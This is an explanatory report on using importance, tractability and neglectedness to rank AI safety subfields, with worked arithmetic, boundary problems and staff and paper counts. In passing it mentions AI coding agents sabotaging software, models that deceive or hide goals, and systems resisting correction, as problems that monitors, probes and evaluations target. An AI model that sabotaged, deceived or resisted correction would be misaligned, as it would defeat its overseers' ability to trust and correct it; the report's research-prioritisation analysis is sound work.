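# Ranking AI safety subfields by importance, neglectedness and tractability

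## What the three factors mean and why they are multiplied

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It divides into subfields, each with its own methods and people. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Governance is work on the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. Field-building brings people, training, money or organisations into AI safety. A foundation deciding what to fund, or a graduate looking for a first job, has to choose among these subfields.

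Funders and career advisers often use the three-factor framework, or ITN, to choose between problems. It combines a problem's importance (how much good would come from solving it fully), its tractability (what share of it a given proportional increase in effort would solve) and its neglectedness (how little effort it already receives). Some writers call these factors scale, solvability and uncrowdedness, respectively. The result is an estimate of marginal value, which is the good that the next person or dollar does, rather than the average across all the people and dollars so far.

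### Where the framework came from

The framework comes from philanthropy, where its first users wanted to compare whole causes. In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell wrote that the founder of a large foundation picks broad areas, such as education or the environment, "from the heart", and professional staff then plan carefully within them. GiveWell's *Strategic cause selection* hypothesised that most of the variation in how much good philanthropists do comes from that first, unexamined choice. GiveWell's early criteria for a good cause were a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be, few people able to close that gap through markets or politics, few other strong funders, and good results from existing funders. Importance and neglectedness are easy to recognise in this list, but tractability is much harder to find.

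GiveWell did this work through GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell Labs update and priority causes* lists the project's first candidates as global health and nutrition, scientific research, reform of academic incentives, and global catastrophic risks. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Holden Karnofsky (2013) then made the cause the unit of analysis and looked for causes where philanthropic money was scarce relative to importance and tractability. *ITN framework*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people working out how to do the most good), credits the quantitative version to the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt in late 2014. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours published this version in 2016 and still uses it for questions such as whether to work on climate change,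 poverty or AI risk.

Coefficient Giving still uses the three factors more loosely, to guide its judgement. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* reports that over a decade the organisation came to put more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, because it found tractability hard to assess over the medium term. Giving the factors different weights is sensible when they guide a judgement, but the equation that 80,000 Hours uses has no place for such weights, because a tenfold difference in any factor changes the answer tenfold.

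### The equation and its units

Donors and job-seekers want to know how much good an extra dollar or person would do. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits this quantity into three ratios that are easier to estimate one at a time.

| Factor | Ratio | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | good done ÷ share of the problem solved | How good would it be to solve the problem? |
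| Tractability | share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources | What share would a doubling of resources solve? |
| Neglectedness | proportional increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar | How much does one more person add, relative to what is already there? |

Multiplying the three ratios cancels the intermediate quantities. "Share of the problem solved" is the denominator of the first and the numerator of the second, and "proportional increase in resources" is the denominator of the second and the numerator of the third. The product is good done per extra person or dollar, which is marginal value.

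The factors are multiplied because they form a chain of conversions, just as a driver multiplies kilometres per litre by litres per euro to get kilometres per euro. Adding importance to neglectedness would be as meaningless as adding those two figures. 80,000 Hours can add its scores because they are logarithms, with two extra points representing a factor of ten. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent.

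Multiplication also means that a problem with a very low value on one factor can rank low overall, even if it scores well on the others. Cotton-Barratt gives two examples in his 2016 talk *Prospecting for Gold*. Helping a single bee for an hour is easy and nobody else is doing it, but hardly anything is at stake. A perpetual motion machine would be very valuable and almost nobody is working on one, but no amount of work will produce it.

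In the notation of calculus, let V be the good done, S the share of the problem solved and R the resources already at work. Then:

dV/dR = (dV/dS) × (dS ÷ (dR/R)) × (1/R)

The left side is marginal value, and the terms on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Cotton-Barratt calls the step mathematically trivial, since the quantities it introduces cancel out, but defends it because the separate terms are easier to interpret and measure. Fin Moorhouse explains in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) that the equation is true by definition, whatever the relation between effort and progress, so it doesn't predict what future work will achieve. Predicting that requires an added assumption about how progress responds to effort.

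### Deriving the neglectedness term

The usual assumption is logarithmic returns: each doubling of effort solves the same further share of the problem. Written out, the share solved is

S = k × ln(R) + a constant

where ln is the natural logarithm and k is a number that is larger for easier problems. A doubling of R always raises ln(R) by about 0.69, so a doubling always solves a further 0.69k of the problem, whether it takes the workforce from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

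Now add one person. The extra progress is

k × ln(R + 1) − k × ln(R) = k × ln(1 + 1/R)

When R is more than a few dozen, ln(1 + 1/R) is very close to 1/R, so the next person solves about k/R of the problem. Multiplying this by importance, I, gives a marginal value of about I × k/R, where k is tractability and 1/R is neglectedness.

Suppose two problems are equally important and equally tractable, so that doubling the workforce on either would solve a further 10% of it. Fifty people work on the first and 500 on the second. Since a doubling solves 0.69k, k is 0.10 ÷ 0.69, or about 0.144. The next person to join the first problem solves 0.144 ÷ 50, or about 0.29% of it. The next person to join the second solves 0.144 ÷ 500, or about 0.029%. If a full solution to either is worth 1,000 units of good, the next person does about 2.9 units of good on the first problem and 0.29 on the second. The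 gap is tenfold because solving a further 10% takes 50 more people on the first problem and 500 more on the second.

The crowded problem would match the small one if it were ten times as important, or so tractable that doubling its workforce would solve all of it. The small problem's lead also shrinks with every person who joins, and disappears at 500 people. A ranking of this kind therefore compares the value of the next person or dollar at present staffing. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes this marginal priority from absolute priority, which is how much the world should spend on a problem in total. Climate change may deserve enormous total spending and still be a low priority for one more donor, because so many others already fund it.

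The same calculation applies to real figures. According to Coefficient Giving, cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis and receives roughly a hundred times as much research money (over $80 billion a year, compared with $800 million). If we measure importance by deaths and assume k is equal for both diseases, the next research dollar would do about twelve times as much good on tuberculosis as on cancer. This conclusion depends as much on the assumption about k as on the recorded deaths and spending.

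Cotton-Barratt's own derivation of the formula gives one reason to assume a logarithm. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (December 2014) considers research problems whose difficulty nobody knows. A solution might need twice the effort spent so far, or a thousand times. If each further doubling of effort seems about equally likely to bring the solution, an extra dollar raises the chance of success by k/z, where k is a constant and z is total spending to date. The value of that dollar is kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution. B, k and 1/z correspond to importance, tractability and neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce these three factors, and he took the match as some evidence that the informal version was robust.

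The model also gives a formula for k. If p is the chance of solving the problem by the time total spending rises from today's level, z, to some level y, then k is p ÷ ln(y/z). A two-thirds chance of a solution by the time spending reaches a hundred times today's total gives a k of about 0.145, close to the figure in the example above. A one-half chance by a thousand times today's total gives about 0.07. So an estimate of tractability can start from a belief about how hard the problem might be.

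However, an AI safety subfield contains many problems, most of them unlike one another. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to such collections. People tend to work on the easiest and most valuable problems first, so over a reasonable range, the field's total progress rises roughly with the logarithm of its resources. This can't continue indefinitely, because if each doubling of resources solved 10% of a problem, ten doublings would solve all of it. Some problems may not have diminishing returns at all, and 1/R is the wrong term for those.

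The period that R covers is also a choice. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* contrasts malaria nets with a malaria vaccine. Nets wear out after about two years, so the value of another net depends on how many others people hand out in the same two years. A vaccine only has to be invented once, so R includes all the research ever done on it. Cotton-Barratt's 2014 paper also gives a version that uses annual spending, for problems where other funders will carry on regardless. If the world spends R dollars a year, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year. He applied this to nuclear fusion, assuming $5 billion of annual spending, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion and an even chance of success within a hundredfold increase in total resources, and estimated about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar.

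### Two definitions of tractability

The research team at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, has used tractability to mean the share of the problem solved by the next person or dollar. In the symbols above, this is k/R, whereas the 80,000 Hours version is k. This definition already accounts for crowding, so neglectedness becomes one of several things that affect tractability, along with political opposition, economic incentives and the amount of coordination a solution needs. Marginal value is then importance times tractability.

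Founders Pledge made the change because anyone who knows all three of the 80,000 Hours quantities already knows the marginal value, so the method seems to require the information that people lack when they turn to it. Importance and current spending can often be quantified, but the response of progress to effort seldom can. Founders Pledge therefore starts by comparing problems on importance relative to resources. It then treats the problems as equally crowded and checks whether the other influences on tractability differ enough to overturn the first ordering. This gives a coarse ranking with no total score. An advantage of the 80,000 Hours version is that many people find it easier to imagine what twice as many researchers would achieve than what another thousand dollars would, especially in a speculative area such as technical AI safety research. The two definitions give the same marginal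 value if the estimates behind them are consistent.

Two problems can rank in opposite order under the 80,000 Hours and Founders Pledge definitions of tractability. In the earlier example, one problem has 50 people working on it and the other has 500. If doubling the workforce would still solve 10% of the 50-person problem but would solve 30% of the 500-person problem, the 500-person problem is three times as tractable in the 80,000 Hours sense. In the Founders Pledge sense it is less than a third as tractable, because one more person would solve about 0.09% of it, compared with 0.29% of the 50-person problem. A claim such as "interpretability is less tractable than governance" could therefore be true in one sense and false in the other. Multiplying a per-person figure by neglectedness counts crowding twice.

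Definitions also change within a single organisation. 80,000 Hours first scored solvability on a qualitative scale. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) announced a new definition, the percentage of the problem that doubling resources would solve, so scores from before and after the change measure different things. The current page describes this percentage both as a share of the problem and as a share of the *remaining* problem. If a problem is already half solved, a tenth of the remainder is a twentieth of the whole, so the importance and tractability estimates have to refer to the same version of the problem.

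"Neglectedness" is also used in more than one sense. Cotton-Barratt prefers "uncrowdedness" because some people call an area neglected when they mean that it deserves more resources. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability*, an explainer for newcomers to effective altruism, defines neglectedness as the good that one additional person would do, which in the 80,000 Hours equation is the product of all three factors. Except where a source defines the terms differently, this report uses the 80,000 Hours definitions, in which tractability is the share of the problem solved by a proportional increase in effort and neglectedness is one divided by the effort already there.

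### From causes to the parts of one cause

The method was made for choosing between causes, but the algebra also allows it to rank the parts of one cause, because a "problem" can be any size. 80,000 Hours tells readers who have already settled on an area that they can use the same questions within it, for instance to choose between research on malaria and research on HIV.

Differences between causes can be so large that a ranking is still right despite considerable error in the estimates. For example, 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion and spending against factory farming at under $100 million, a more than three-thousandfold difference. Within AI safety, the difference may be whether 50 or 500 people work on something. 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a comparison only when the total scores differ by at least four points, which is a factor of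 a hundred. It treats a difference of three points or fewer as a close call, which includes the tenfold, or two-point, gap in the worked example.

*Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability* observes that importance tends to decide which broad cause people favour, while disagreements within a cause tend to depend on tractability. 80,000 Hours considers tractability the hardest factor to score, because it requires a forecast, while scores for the other two can often be based on things that already exist.

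The parts of a cause also depend on one another. Karnofsky defined a cause partly as a field where people are likely to interact and where judging their work takes overlapping knowledge. A cure for malaria is worth about the same whatever happens to factory farms, which belong to a different cause. But the value of an evaluation that detects a dangerous ability in a model depends on whether a company or regulator will act on the result, and so on how governance is going. Anyone estimating the importance of evaluations or governance must first decide where one subfield ends and the other begins.

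## Drawing the boundaries of a subfield and estimating its importance

Published lists of AI safety subfields range from fewer than twenty items to more than a hundred. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 technical sub-areas in 20 categories. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a count of papers at three machine-learning conferences, uses 17 subdomains. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted papers at ten conferences, using the same 17 subdomains and two more. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, lists 27 topics in seven groups, plus four, such as fairness, that the researcher considered less closely related to safety.

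The lists also contain different kinds of items. The 2025 taxonomy lists research areas, not threats or stages in a model's life, and its author acknowledges that some areas overlap. O'Brien and colleagues included only technical work on a model or its immediate surroundings and left governance for a future survey. None of these lists has an entry for field-building, so a funder who wants to compare interpretability with training programmes can't use any of them unchanged.

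Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025), a catalogue of research agendas, shows how unsettled the categories are. It replaced the previous year's main division, between "control" and "understanding", with one between "black-box" and "white-box" methods. It also sorts the agendas by problem. In *Orthodox Problems* (2025), 24 agendas bear on the difficulty of specifying human values and six on the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist correction. By number of agendas, resistance to correction is four times as neglected, but a ranking of methods would not show this gap. The catalogue's *Evals* (2025) also divides evaluations much more finely than the conference counts do.

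| List | Items | Where evaluations appear |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 105 in 20 categories | Nine sub-areas in two evaluation categories, and a few elsewhere |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 17 | One subdomain for dangerous capabilities |
| Silva | 19 in 7 groups | Separate subdomains for dangerous capabilities, for harm and trustworthiness, and for third-party auditing |
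| *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* | 27 in 7 groups | Benchmarking and red-teaming (searching for a model's flaws), in a group with monitoring and containment |
| Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety | Individual research agendas | Separate agendas for general capabilities, autonomy, weapons knowledge and self-awareness, among others |

### How splitting and merging change a ranking

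O'Brien and colleagues ranked the 76 sub-areas that drew enough responses by multiplying each one's average importance rating by its average tractability rating. The seven sub-areas in their interpretability category rank from 13th (validating and applying interpretability methods) to 60th (analysing the features and circuits inside a model). If we merge the seven and average their scores, interpretability ranks about 39th out of 70. A funder reading the merged list would probably pass over the whole category, including the sub-area that ranked 13th on its own.

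Splitting also gives evaluations several places near the top instead of one. Tests for weapons knowledge, deception and hacking ability rank 2nd, 3rd and 5th. If they were merged into one item, it would still rank 2nd, but two other sub-areas would move into the top five. O'Brien and colleagues report that six of their top ten sub-areas concern evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but that number depends partly on how many evaluation items they listed.

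The three-factor equation is less sensitive than a rating scale to how boundaries are drawn. Suppose an analyst splits an area with importance I, tractability k and R people into two equal halves. Each half has half the importance and half the staff, so its marginal value is (I/2) × k ÷ (R/2), the same Ik/R as the whole. On a five-point scale, both halves can keep the whole area's score, because raters don't halve their agreement with a statement when the area gets smaller. Dividing an area more finely then gives it more chances to appear near the top of the ranking.

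An uneven split does change the answer, and it should. If an area is worth 10 units and has 200 people in it, and k is 0.1, the next person adds 10 × 0.1 ÷ 200, or 0.005 units. Suppose 180 of those people work on a part worth 6 units and the other 20 on a part worth 4, with the same k for both. The next person then adds about 0.003 units in the crowded part and 0.02 in the small one, a sixfold difference that does not show in the merged figure. The merged figure is the average over the people already there, so it applies to a newcomer who, like them, has a 90% chance of working in the crowded part.

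It makes sense to rank the narrowest areas that the next person or dollar would actually go to. A broader area is better when the same work helps several parts of it, or when the funder can't control which part gets the money.

Boundaries also affect how neglected a subfield looks. Silva found 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations among 2,182 safety papers, whereas *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found 55 among 2,328. Judged by papers alone, the subfield looks about five times as neglected in Silva's count. The two counts cover different conferences and years, but they also use different categories. Silva has two extra subdomains, one for harm and trustworthiness evaluations and one for auditing. Together they hold 104 papers, some of which would probably have counted as dangerous-capability evaluations under the shorter list of categories.

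### Errors that come from loose boundaries

Suppose an analyst defines interpretability by its goal, "knowing whether a model is deceptive", but measures its neglectedness by counting only the people who work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the circuits inside a model. The analyst is then estimating the importance of a broad problem but counting the people who work on one approach to it. Other people look for deception by building test scenarios, monitoring what models do, or training simple detectors, called probes, on a model's internal activity. If 100 people do mechanistic interpretability and 400 use the other approaches (both numbers are invented), neglectedness is 1/500, and using 1/100 instead inflates the marginal value fivefold.

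The analyst can correct this by counting all 500 people, or by keeping the 100 and estimating the importance of only the part of the problem that reverse-engineering could solve. Even then, some researchers are hard to place. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes an agenda that uses lightweight tools such as probes to detect hidden goals, without trying to reverse-engineer the model completely. Its researchers belong in a count of people working on deception, but an analyst could reasonably leave them out of a count of mechanistic interpretability staff. Analysts are most likely to undercount the people working on a problem when a subfield has its own name and community, because they can easily overlook relevant work under other names.

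Widening a problem can also raise its score when the money would go to exactly the same work. Some users of the framework call this the "cause-stuffing pump". Take a subfield that builds monitors to catch AI coding agents sabotaging software, and suppose its estimated marginal value equals that of some rival subfield. Its advocates redefine the goal as keeping all future AI systems under human control. The problems they have added are together 1,000 times as important as the original one, and hardly anyone works on them, so importance rises about 1,000-fold while the headcount barely changes. The advocates admit that the enlarged problem is harder. However, a common rule of thumb is that problems seldom differ in tractability by more than a factor of 100, so they cut tractability by 100 and no more. The combined change is

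1,000 (importance) × 1/100 (tractability) × 1 (neglectedness) = 10

The subfield now looks ten times as good as its rival, although the next person to join would build the same monitors.

The mistake is in the tractability figure. If doubling the staff would have solved 10% of the original problem and none of the added ones, it solves only about 0.01% of the enlarged problem. Tractability has fallen about 1,000-fold, which cancels the rise in importance. The rule of thumb may be reasonable for a self-contained problem that someone has a plan for solving, but it fails for a bundle whose largest parts nobody knows how to approach. Advocates can make this mistake without intending to mislead, because people naturally describe a subfield's mission in terms that often include goals its present methods can't reach.

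Some approaches can solve only part of a problem, however many people work on them. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, but no amount of it would stop a government from using an obedient system to seize power. A perfect evaluation doesn't make a dangerous model safe either, because somebody still has to act on the result. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, add that every safety technique relies on fallible people to write its code and on physical devices that can malfunction, so none can be perfectly reliable.

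When an approach has such a ceiling, the importance estimate should count only the part of the problem that the approach could solve. Suppose the whole problem is worth 100 units, the approach could solve at most 20% of it, and doubling the effort would solve a tenth of that 20%. The doubling is worth 2 units, but an analyst who forgot the ceiling would value it at 10. Ranking problems instead of approaches doesn't remove this difficulty, because money given to a problem still has to fund particular approaches.

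### A procedure for estimating importance

Once the boundary is fixed, importance is the amount of harm that a full solution could be expected to prevent. One way to estimate it is to list the routes by which AI could cause serious harm and ask how much the solution would help with each:

I = Σ (r × s × a)

Here r is the risk a route carries, s is the share of that risk a full solution would remove if people used it, and a is the chance that developers or governments use it. The symbol Σ means the results for all routes are added together.

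Several published lists can supply the routes to harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, list eight for existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's long-term potential. They include turning AI into weapons, deception by AI systems, systems that seek power, and locking in one group's values. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* introduces a study in which 272 experts prioritised 24 domains of risk. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they expected the five most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information.

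An analyst's list of risks can determine a subfield's importance before any estimating begins. O'Brien and colleagues set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage, which includes many events that would not threaten humanity's future. Silva objects that AI developers' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no threshold for racial discrimination. Work that prevents discrimination gets an importance of zero if no risk on the list involves discrimination. Silva deliberately used the developers' narrow definition of safety, which put most research on social bias in a separate ethics class. Only 8 of the remaining 2,182 safety papers mention race. An analyst may have good reasons to rank only catastrophic risks, but a low score for work on bias then results from that choice and isn't evidence about the work itself.

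The table below applies the procedure to dangerous-capability evaluations. All its numbers are illustrative, and the total risk from AI is set at 100 units.

| Route to harm | Risk carried (r) | Share removed if used (s) | Chance of use (a) | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattacks | 30 | 30% | 60% | 5.4 |
| Loss of control over an AI system | 40 | 20% | 50% | 4.0 |
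| Centralisation of power | 20 | 5% | 20% | 0.2 |
| False information | 10 | 0% | not applicable | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | | 9.6 |

A full solution means tests that reveal all of a model's dangerous capabilities before its release. "Use" means that a developer or regulator delays, repairs or withholds a model that fails. The share removed for misuse is only 30% because an attacker might steal a model or use one whose developer never tested it. If developers and regulators were certain to act on the tests, the total would be 18 units instead of 9.6. If they acted half as often as the table assumes, the total would be 4.8.

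The chance that a solution will be used therefore matters as much as its technical promise, but is easy to leave out. O'Brien and colleagues asked whether solving an area's problems *and implementing the solutions* would greatly reduce severe harm, so their importance ratings don't account for the chance of adoption. The MIT experts considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but assigned most of the responsibility for addressing them to developers and governments. So the organisations that would have to adopt a solution would often suffer less without it than users and the public would.

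The probability that developers will use a technique depends partly on what they must give up to make a system safe, usually some of its performance. Dung and Mai call this the "safety tax". Their extreme example is building only AI as weak as that of 2010, which would prevent catastrophe but which hardly anyone would agree to. The probability also depends on how well the technique fits into the way companies now build models. Training on human feedback and interventions based on interpretability fit easily. Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but not act, needs new architectures and training methods, so its chance of use should be lower even if its s is high.

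Hendrycks and Mazeika define importance differently, as the risk reduced by *substantial progress* on a problem. This is usually less than the risk reduced by a full solution, so an analyst shouldn't mix the two measures in one ranking. They consider a problem more important if it influences many ways AI could fail, so they rate anomaly detection highly. It alerts operators when a model encounters or does something unusual, which could help against misuse, unexpected abilities and perhaps deception.

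They would also object that a strict reading of the table excludes indirect causes of accidents, such as a poor safety culture or the high cost of safety features, because it asks researchers to connect their work directly to a particular failure. The procedure can count some work on these causes through the chance of use. If cheaper safety features raised that chance from 50% to 60% on the loss-of-control route, evaluations alone would gain 0.8 units, and other subfields would gain too. The importance of making safety cheaper is the sum of those gains. Effects on safety culture are harder to express this way, so the procedure will probably undervalue them.

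### Subfields that overlap or depend on each other

The importance of different subfields can't be added together like the contributions of the separate routes in the table, because two subfields may prevent the same disaster. Many developers rely on "defence in depth", using several protections so that one can work where another fails. Dung and Mai imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion (0.1^10) if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they always coincide, in which case nine of the techniques contribute nothing.

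Each technique would remove 90% of the risk on its own, so adding up all ten would give the impossible total of 900%. An estimate has to start from the protections that will exist anyway. If one technique is already in place, a second one that fails independently removes 90% of the remaining tenth, which is 9% of the original risk. If the second technique fails in exactly the same cases as the first, it removes none of the remaining risk.

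A less reliable technique can be the better choice if it fails in different cases from the technique already in use. Suppose the existing technique fails 10% of the time. One candidate fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing technique also fails. Another fails 20% of the time, independently of the existing technique. Adding the first candidate leaves a 5% chance that both techniques fail, while adding the second leaves 10% × 20%, or 2%. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour techniques with different causes of failure over more reliable ones. They compared seven alignment techniques against seven possible causes of failure and tentatively found that the techniques shared many of them. If they are right, adding a technique similar to existing ones reduces risk less than one would expect from its success rate.

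Hendrycks and Mazeika describe a milder form of overlap, writing risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure to it, and robustness research makes systems less vulnerable. A subfield that halved its own term would remove 50% of the risk by itself, but if all three did so, together they would remove only 87.5%. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the multiplication sign only as shorthand for interaction, so this arithmetic is a rough guide at best.

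Other subfields are worth little except in combination. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that good evaluations and effective regulation would together remove 20 units of risk, but that either alone would remove only 2. Evaluations are then worth 18 units if effective regulation is adopted and 2 if it isn't. The value of regulation depends on evaluations in the same way, so an analyst who credited each with 18 units would count 36 units of benefit where only 20 exist. If effective regulation has a 40% chance of being adopted, the expected importance of evaluations is 0.4 × 18 + 0.6 × 2, or 8.4 units.

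An estimate of this kind changes with developments in the other subfield. A strong new law would make evaluations more important, and a breakthrough in testing would make regulation more important. The chance-of-use column in the earlier table already includes a forecast about governance, so every other subfield's table should use the same forecast. When a single grant would pay for both kinds of work, as it might for a team that writes testing standards, it is simpler to treat them as one item, which also avoids double counting.

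### Work that could do harm

A subfield's importance may also be lower than it looks because some safety work increases risk. One way it can do so is by making models more capable in general, which Hendrycks and Mazeika call a "capabilities externality". For example, training a model to satisfy its users tends to make it more intelligent, since users prefer intelligent models. A project to make models more truthful may simply make them more accurate. In image recognition, more accurate models also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so this safety measure improves even without safety work. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure general ability alongside safety, and to show that they have improved the balance between the two.

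The same worry came up in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. Its top-ranked sub-area is forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow, and one respondent feared that the resulting advances in AI capabilities could cancel the safety benefit. Safety work can also do harm by failing. An unreliable test for dangerous abilities might persuade a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered in 2022 that many companies had no credible safety effort that could falsely reassure them, but accepted that a false sense of security could become a danger later.

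Some people want to add a fourth factor to the framework, for the chance that progress in a subfield would make things worse. They argue from risk management that someone who makes many bets should limit the worst outcome of each, because a ruinous loss would leave them unable to keep betting and win it back.

The usual reply to adding a separate penalty for possible harm is that importance measures good done, which can be negative. Suppose a line of research has an 80% chance of removing 5 units of risk and a 20% chance of adding 10. Its expected value is 4 − 2 = 2 units, the same as research that is certain to remove 2 units. If the importance estimate already includes the possible 10 units of harm, a separate penalty counts that harm twice. The argument about ruin doesn't change this when the units are percentage points of the probability of a permanent catastrophe, because the option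 with the lowest expected total risk also has the lowest chance of ruin.

I think the reply is right about the arithmetic, but there are practical reasons to estimate harm separately. When asked how much good a solution would do, people tend to think of the benefits. The 80,000 Hours scores are logarithms, and a negative number has no logarithm, so a subfield that does net harm can't receive a score. Importance also describes a full solution, while the harm may come from a partial one. For example, a detector that misses half the cases of deception might give false reassurance, which a perfect detector wouldn't. Multiplying the value of the perfect detector by the share of the problem solved would then make early work look beneficial when it could be harmful.

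Analysts need to assess the harm from faster AI progress at the margin, as they would any benefit. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety researchers should leave general capabilities research to others because it is far from neglected. This lack of neglect also implies that a small safety team's accidental contribution usually adds little to what others would have achieved anyway. The harm is greater if the team discovers something that others would have missed for years, so analysts have to estimate how much sooner the advance arrives because of the team's work.

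## Counting the people and money already in a subfield

Estimating a subfield's neglectedness means measuring the effort it already receives. Analysts of AI safety have counted people, papers and grants, and the results differ so much that a ranking can depend on what they count.

### Counting people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), by Stephen McAleese, estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) were working on technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the equivalent in part-time work. McAleese searched for organisations that focus on AI safety and intuitively guessed each one's FTEs after looking at its team page, LinkedIn profiles and published output. The estimate can therefore miss people who work on AI safety elsewhere, such as a university researcher who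 spends half the week on alignment but whose group McAleese didn't list.

Each organisation in the technical list has one category. The active organisations have 122 FTEs in interpretability, 100 in evaluations, 82 in the safety of large language models, 190 in a miscellaneous category and 110 in smaller areas. The non-technical list has 223 FTEs under governance, 161 under research, 79 under advocacy and 26 elsewhere.

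Giving each organisation a single category miscounts staff at the large ones. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, but Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the post accompanying the catalogue of research agendas discussed earlier, lists separate Anthropic teams for evaluations, stress-testing and other work. Google DeepMind has an interpretability team, yet its 30 FTEs are all in the miscellaneous category. The evaluations figure comes from three organisations, the UK's AI Security Institute (50), METR (31) and Apollo Research (19). If half of Anthropic's 40 FTEs belonged under evaluations, that subfield would have 120 FTEs and interpretability 102, reversing their order.

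Field-building has no category of its own. Four organisations that train, host or recruit researchers (MATS, Constellation, the London Initiative for AI Safety and Apart Research) have 78 FTEs between them, all listed under miscellaneous technical research. This is only a rough proxy for the number of field-builders, because some of those people do research themselves and field-builders at other organisations are missing. The boundary of governance is also unclear, since the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, is listed under research. Adding everyone under research and advocacy to governance would raise the governance total from 223 FTEs to 463.

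Readers of the headcount found errors in both directions. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, while the list had 10. The list had 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member guessed that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of transformative AI. Another reader noticed that McAleese had revised the figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the true current total might be 50–100% higher than the estimate. McAleese attributed the revisions partly to a change in method. If every subfield were undercounted by the same proportion, all of AI safety would look more neglected than it is, but the ranking of its subfields by neglectedness wouldn't change.

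Undercounting some subfields more than others would change their order, and work inside AI companies is the most likely source of such an undercount. Olson (2026) reported a rough estimate of the companies' safety staffing in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mint's reprint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai found 373 full-time safety staff among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese's two lists include a total of 105 FTEs at the first three companies and have no entry for xAI.

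Much of this gap comes from differing definitions. McAleese counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, plus some governance staff. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles for anyone whose work might make AI safe to use, including people who protect users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts and bug bounty participants. Even so, all the companies except xAI, which didn't reply, called the estimate too low, though none offered another figure. Anthropic said that all its key teams did safety work and that 119 "materially understates" its safety staff. Glass.ai didn't divide its totals by subfield, so an analyst who accepts them still has to guess how many of Anthropic's 119 work on interpretability.

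Arb Research estimated staff for individual research agendas instead of organisations. It estimated that 10 to 50 FTEs work on unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a trained model. That range leaves the value of the next person uncertain by a factor of five, even if importance and tractability are certain. For "iterative alignment", which adjusts a model's behaviour by optimising its output, the estimate is over 500 "in some sense", nearly as many as in McAleese's whole technical list. Most of those people work on the teams that turn a newly trained model into a product, and whether they count as safety staff depends on the analyst's definition. The agenda figures also can't be added up because the same people and work can appear under several agendas, according to the catalogue's *Methodology* page. The catalogue doesn't cover policy and strategy.

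### Counting papers

The previous section compared Silva's categories with those used in a count of machine-learning conference papers. That count covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 through ICML 2026. A language model read each title and abstract and judged 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, to be about AI safety. Interpretability was the largest subdomain, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Dangerous-capability evaluations had 55, and policy and governance had 26.

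A paper count includes people whom a list of safety organisations misses. As a second check, a full-text search found links to known safety organisations, training programmes or funders in about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers. The search will have missed some links, but most of the papers probably came from researchers outside the organisations that a headcount like McAleese's would list.

A count of conference papers leaves out preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of AI safety work. The omission affects some subfields far more than others. Governance researchers write mainly for officials, law journals and policy institutes, so their count of 26 papers mostly reflects how seldom they submit to machine-learning conferences. Evaluators often publish in other forms too. Arb Research notes that much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in its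 system cards, the long documents that accompany new models.

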